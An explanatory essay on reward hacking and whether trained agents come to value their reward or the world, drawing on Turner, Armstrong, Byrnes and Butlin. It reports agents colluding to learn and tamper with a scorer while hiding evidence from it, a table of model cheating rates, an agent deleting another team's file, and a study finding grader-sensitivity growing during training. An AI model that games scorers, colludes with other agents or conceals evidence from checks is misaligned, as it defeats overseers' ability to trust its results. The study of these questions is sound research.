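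About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or wanted shared infrastructure and credentials.

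Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they didn't trust it because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Much of the agents' later work was therefore an attempt to satisfy a check that existed only in their beliefs. This behavior could be explained by the agents having a model of the scorer, but not by a simple habit of submitting answers that looked correct.

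The agents' values are less clear. An agent may have treated a passing score as the goal, or as proof that it had done what it was told. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is odd behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own score. But some of these agents believed they were already disqualified, so they may have had little to lose. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, despite their interest in hiding evidence from the scorer.

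The incident isn't a clear example of condition (e) either. An agent with an impossible task couldn't choose the real object over the fake one, although it could have reported that the task was impossible. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data covered only about a week.

### How much cheating rates differ

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't.

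| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. Capable models evidently don't have to cheat often, and how developers train them probably matters a great deal. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, according to Gray Swan, models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they did the task.

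Only part of this cheating resembles R2. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. It did free the space, so its fault was carelessness about other people rather than a preference for the measurement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used an automatic monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

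### What an exploit reveals about a goal

Suppose an agent fakes a video of a happy woman and earns a high score. It may value the score itself, or something that accompanied the score in training, such as happy-looking videos or a viewer's approval. Or it may just have a habit of doing what worked before that serves no goal. Turner's objection that reward isn't what a trained agent optimises is mostly an argument for the last two explanations.

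Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from one fake video, but they might be able to by changing the situation. If the agent learns that videos no longer affect its score, it should stop making them if it values the score and continue if it values the videos. It might also continue out of habit. To separate a habit from a goal, researchers could remove the agent's usual method of making videos. An agent with a goal should look for another method, and an agent with only a habit probably won't.

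In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried a version of the first change on language models. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses that style than the second does. If they use it 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties should have a gap near zero, and one that follows the other authority should have a negative gap.

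They applied this to successive versions of a model from an OpenAI training run that had no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the model's preference for other authorities stayed comparatively flat. As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second such model, which had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly.

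Testing whether a model's behavior changes when only its beliefs about the grader change gives better evidence about its goals than counting exploits, because a fixed habit shouldn't depend on those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests without ever thinking about reward. Such a model exploits its rewards without seeking them. Their measure still doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else, such as protection from being modified.

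In one test of honesty, a model has to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needs for its task, so it can finish only by breaking that promise. Late in training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early on. A low cheating rate in a public test could therefore come from a model that is disposed not to cheat, or from one that has correctly guessed that the test penalises cheating.

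## What human beings show about valuing more than one's senses

A woman knows her sister only through her senses, and the rewards that shape her habits arise inside her head. Yet she would almost certainly refuse to trade her sister's actual happiness for a convincing film of a happy sister. She seems to have something like R1, even though she learned from a sensory feed. Researchers disagree about how much we can infer about machines from this.

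### An example that already works

Turner argued in 2022 that alignment research should start from cases like hers, an approach he says he learned from Quintin Pope. Other researchers had been trying to define an ideal agent, like AIXI, that would fill the universe with real diamonds instead of tampering with the sensors that count them. Turner pointed out that some people already value diamonds. Nobody knows whether the AIXI problem has a neat solution, but something causes these people's values, so an explanation exists.

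Turner imagines an alien visitor whose species solved the alignment problem by building computers out of protein, which are human beings. The aliens trained them with crude rewards, such as a circuit that responds when the sensors detect a certain carbohydrate, and some of them ended up with your values. The visitor has forgotten the details but leaves a few billion of the computers behind. Turner thinks studying them should be the top priority for many alignment researchers.

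One commenter objected that people mostly care about others of roughly equal power and much less about animals, so whatever makes people kind might fail in an agent far stronger than everyone else. Supporters cited parents, pet owners and vegans as people who care about those with less power. One added that the same mechanism might work in a much stronger agent, just as the aerodynamics of bird flight also works for aircraft that can lift a ton, though no bird can.

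Turner expects trained agents to care about some part of reality by default, but thinks it is harder to get them to care about a particular part. This distinction matters for Armstrong's example because videos are part of reality too. An agent that wants real screens to show real footage of smiling faces has values about the world, but it still has R2.

### Stock tickers and contraception

Armstrong replied with the example of an AI that runs a company and gets its reward from a ticker showing the share price. While the AI is weak, it makes the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker. Its reward function hasn't changed, but it can now control the ticker independently of the company's value.

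Armstrong thought people had done something similar with contraception. Their values once seemed to combine having children with enjoying sex, and contraception let them keep the enjoyment without the children. Most people now consider this faithful to what they valued all along. He suspected that a survey taken before contraception would have produced much more mixed answers, and that we tend to decide in hindsight that the values that survived were the true ones. He granted that people have some skill at extending their values to new situations, but doubted that the purely human way of doing this would work all the way up to superintelligence.

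Turner rejected both examples. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes the agent's thinking, so it is not best understood as a kind of utility function. The desires for sex and for children probably came from different past rewards, so someone who acts on one without the other isn't chasing a reward signal.

Turner may well be right about the mechanism, but that should give a designer little comfort. If we compare natural selection to a designer, sexual pleasure was its proxy for reproduction, and people separated the two once they had the technology. Still, couples who use contraception usually want each other, not films of each other. The example is good evidence that learned goals can depart from whatever the reward once tracked, but weaker evidence that they come to concern only sensory experience.

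### How value attaches to concepts

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has a more detailed account of why people don't simply pursue reward. He sets out much of it in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and the discussion below it. The post criticises a plan by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton to train powerful agents on measurable signals such as profit, health and pleasure.

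In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes the brain as running two learning algorithms. One improves the world model. If someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, your beliefs change but your desires don't. The other adjusts a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good an idea or plan is, so that it predicts reward better. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you will want to do it again.

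People choose plans by consulting the value function, which the reward function affects only after they have acted. Value attaches to concepts that have tended to come just before reward. The idea of going to a sweet shop therefore seems good because it brings to mind eating sweets, and the person doesn't need to predict any future feeling.

Byrnes imagines an AI agent that gets a reward whenever a button on the wall is pressed. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and may seize control of it. But it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it knows how buttons and wires work. Doing so would destroy what it currently values most and also make it stop caring about it.

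A simplified learning rule shows why experience matters. After each experience, the value V of a concept moves part of the way towards the reward *r*:

new V = V + α(*r* − V)

Suppose α is 0.3, pressing the button is worth 1, and the agent at first values a video of the button just as highly. The video brings no reward, so its value falls to 0.7 after one viewing and 0.49 after two. The value of shorting the wire starts at −1, so the agent leaves the wire alone. But if it shorted the wire once and received a reward of 10, that value would rise to 2.3, and the agent would prefer the wire to the button from then on.

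Byrnes compares this to addictive drugs. Many people avoid trying them, although the drugs would be rewarding, because the value function that makes the decision hasn't yet learned from the experience. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as disulfiram or naltrexone to change how rewarding alcohol or opioids will be. For a similar reason, Hibbard's agents with model-based utility functions don't rewrite themselves.

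The video of the button loses its value only because the reward comes from the button itself. If a program computes the reward from the agent's camera, a fake video earns the full reward and its value stays at 1, even if the agent knows the video is fake. Hunger protects people from this kind of mistake, since a picture of a meal has no calories. Social feelings protect them less well, and many people cry at films about fictional characters.

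### The mathematician and the rabbit

A commenter called cousin_it asked Byrnes why a mathematician would refuse a drug that made them feel they had solved the Riemann hypothesis, which was still an open problem at the time. Byrnes replied that solving it isn't an innate reward. He guessed that mathematicians are really motivated by curiosity and by a drive to feel liked or admired, and he predicted different answers to different offers:

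| Offer | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| A pill that leads to working out something important and enjoying people's admiration, but not to solving the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, since this sounds like solving a different problem |
| A pill that gives a false memory of having solved it | No |
| A pill that gives the same good feeling without the insight or the admiration | No, because it sounds like cocaine |
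| The solution, told in secret, with full public credit | Yes, for at least some people |

These are guesses about imaginary mathematicians, but they are less flattering than what the original question suggested, because someone who accepts the secret solution wants the applause more than the achievement.

Another of cousin_it's examples is a better test of whether people care about the world. Two buttons each make a rabbit disappear and give you a pill that erases your memory of it, but one also causes the rabbit pain. You would feel the same afterwards whichever you pressed, but you would still choose the painless one. Byrnes argues that ideas seem good or bad when you consider them, and the idea of hurting the rabbit seems bad when you are choosing.

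### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the outside world. A *non-behaviourist* reward function also depends on what the agent is thinking. Both R1 and R2 are behaviourist, so his distinction concerns the reward that trains an agent, regardless of the goal the agent ends up with.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a spider. A brain can have an innate circuit that produces an unpleasant reaction when a large spider is in view. If nothing else triggered the reaction, a person could learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes, as if their reward function were over a video feed. But people don't feel safe closing their eyes when a spider is nearby. He thinks this is because the system that generates the reward also learns to respond to the *thought* of a nearby spider.

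He explains compassion similarly. Suppose an all-powerful being offers to give your spouse a small bubble tea if you press a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens. The planet is so far away that no signal from it could ever reach you, and nobody will find out what you did. You refuse because the thought of vaporising the aliens is itself unpleasant. Now suppose an AI in a laboratory has a behaviourist reward function and sometimes gains by breaking rules without being caught. It has no such unpleasant thought to stop it, and each success teaches it that undetected rule-breaking is good.

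It is harder to explain how a brain could come to recognise the thought of a suffering person. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) treats this as a symbol grounding problem. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a part whose wiring the genes specify, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genes can't encode which neurons in a particular cortex will come to represent a friend in pain.

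His proposed solution starts with crude innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch. When they fire, a second system learns which patterns of thought go with the presence of a person. When no person is present, that system stops learning but keeps responding. Thinking of someone far away can therefore trigger the compassion people learned from those they met, without causing them to unlearn it.

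This is probably the most useful idea in the human case for reward designers. It suggests training a detector only where the feed is trustworthy, then protecting it from what the agent experiences elsewhere. But the detectors would be imprecise. Byrnes argues in *I don’t think that theory [social status] explains quite as much* that the genetic mechanism couldn't make people want something as specific as social status.

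Rewarding thoughts also creates new ways to cheat. Byrnes suspects that people get small doses of approval, perhaps 10,000 times a day, by imagining how they look to others, with no admirer present. He considers non-behaviourist rewards necessary but not sufficient for safe reinforcement learning, and he thinks one of them, curiosity, makes misalignment worse.

### A delicate balance

To cousin_it, this looked "awfully delicate". A simple agent would enjoy videos of the button. A slightly smarter one would care about the button itself, and an even smarter one would trace the wire from the button to its own reward circuit. On this view, people stop at the right point because evolution did much of the learning before they were born and culture did more afterwards. Designers might then have to instil concern for the world from outside, since an agent's own reinforcement learning wouldn't produce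 it.

Byrnes answered that understanding a drug doesn't make anyone addicted to it. That seems right, and it refutes the idea that intelligence alone pulls an agent towards its reward circuit. But somebody still has to choose a reward function that leads to the right concept, so the worry about tuning remains. Another commenter thought evolution might have made many complicated adjustments to the brain's connections and learning rules to prevent the most harmful kinds of reward hacking, leaving a mishmash that would be little help to AI designers. Byrnes knew of no case where the brain's architecture does this, and thought changes to the reward function could have been enough.

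The same commenter asked why people don't simply form groups and admire one another as much as possible. Byrnes replied that friends do enjoy each other's approval, but that the drive responds mainly to people who feel important. He admitted he didn't fully understand human social instincts. The commenter also found it plausible that people would choose wireheading after enough reflection, in which case our present reluctance may be weak evidence of what a wiser agent would want.

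*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a more general difficulty. If an agent's desires keep updating, they fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. If the updates stop, the agent has to extend its existing concepts to new situations, a problem Byrnes calls concept extrapolation. He offers no solution. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he is still struggling with two related dilemmas, one about updating visceral reactions and the other about values drifting over time. But he thinks a safe reward function probably exists, partly because some very intelligent and ambitious people have good values.

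### Is a goal about reward or about its causes?

The argument so far assumes that people have reward functions much as machines do. *AI alignment and human reward* (2021), by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, examines that assumption and asks whether AI systems that learn human values should aim at our reward functions. Butlin defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable when learning what else to value. People value food and some social interactions from the start, but they have to learn to value books or a particular friend.

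In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward as an input from outside. Animals receive no such input, so they have to judge how rewarding something is from what they perceive and then generate a signal internally. Butlin discusses Andrew Barto's proposal that the reinforcement learner is therefore only a part of the mind. Direct stimulation of the brain could give that part a highly rewarding life. If reward instead belongs to meals and friendships, stimulation only imitates the signal they produce.

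Butlin's definition doesn't fully settle the matter, because a "social interaction" could be with a friend or with a convincing simulation. If the reward requires real friends, he argues, a life high in reward would be good in important ways. It might lack knowledge and achievement, though an innate reward for learning could supply some of these. But if pleasure is the reward, a very pleasant life in Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which simulates whatever experiences a person wants, would be just as high in reward. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good.

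This creates a problem even for an AI that has found the people behind its videos. If it decides that helping a woman means maximising *her* reward, it must still work out whether her reward depends on her friendships or on the signals in her brain. The AI faced the same ambiguity about whether its own reward depended on the video feed or the people behind it. Butlin also doubts that she has a single reward function, since people seem to learn values through several systems, and he allows that she may have none.

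### What one species can show

People show that a learner can come to care about things beyond its senses, even when all its information comes through them. We can't infer from this how often it would happen in machines, because billions of people are variations on one biological design and so are closer to a single example.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives, and points out that intelligent sociopaths can understand other people's minds perfectly well without caring about them. An accurate model of people is therefore not enough to produce R1. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* lists the belief that kindness comes naturally as one of the human intuitions that may mislead us about AI.

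A reader of Byrnes attributed more of human compassion to culture than he did. For most of history, people lived alongside slavery with hardly any objection, and wider forms of compassion spread only after people had reasoned about them and taught them to others. If so, language models may have absorbed some of this compassion from human writing. Byrnes accepts that a language model's kindness is some evidence of good dispositions, because the model inherits much of its behaviour from people, but he doesn't extend this to agents trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning. The OpenAI training run that Højmark and colleagues studied lends some support to his caution, since the model's sensitivity to its grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued.

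Humans also evolved with unusually reliable cues about other people. Before screens, a moving face with a human voice almost always belonged to a person, so a brain could safely learn about people from those cues. An AI trained on internet video can't rely on them in the same way.

A person can avoid a drug for a lifetime, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning can't be counted on never to try faking its reward, because it learns by trying things, often on a huge scale. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stumbling on a way to fake its reward in each episode, the chance that it never does so in 100,000 episodes is about 1 in 22,000. One success might not change its values permanently, but the same training would reinforce later successes.

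People also behave well partly because of their circumstances. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that the social norms and institutions that constrain us don't constrain AI systems. People also can't easily edit their own desires, since brain surgery is much harder than changing code. We don't know how many people would keep caring about the world if they could adjust their own reward circuits easily and in private.
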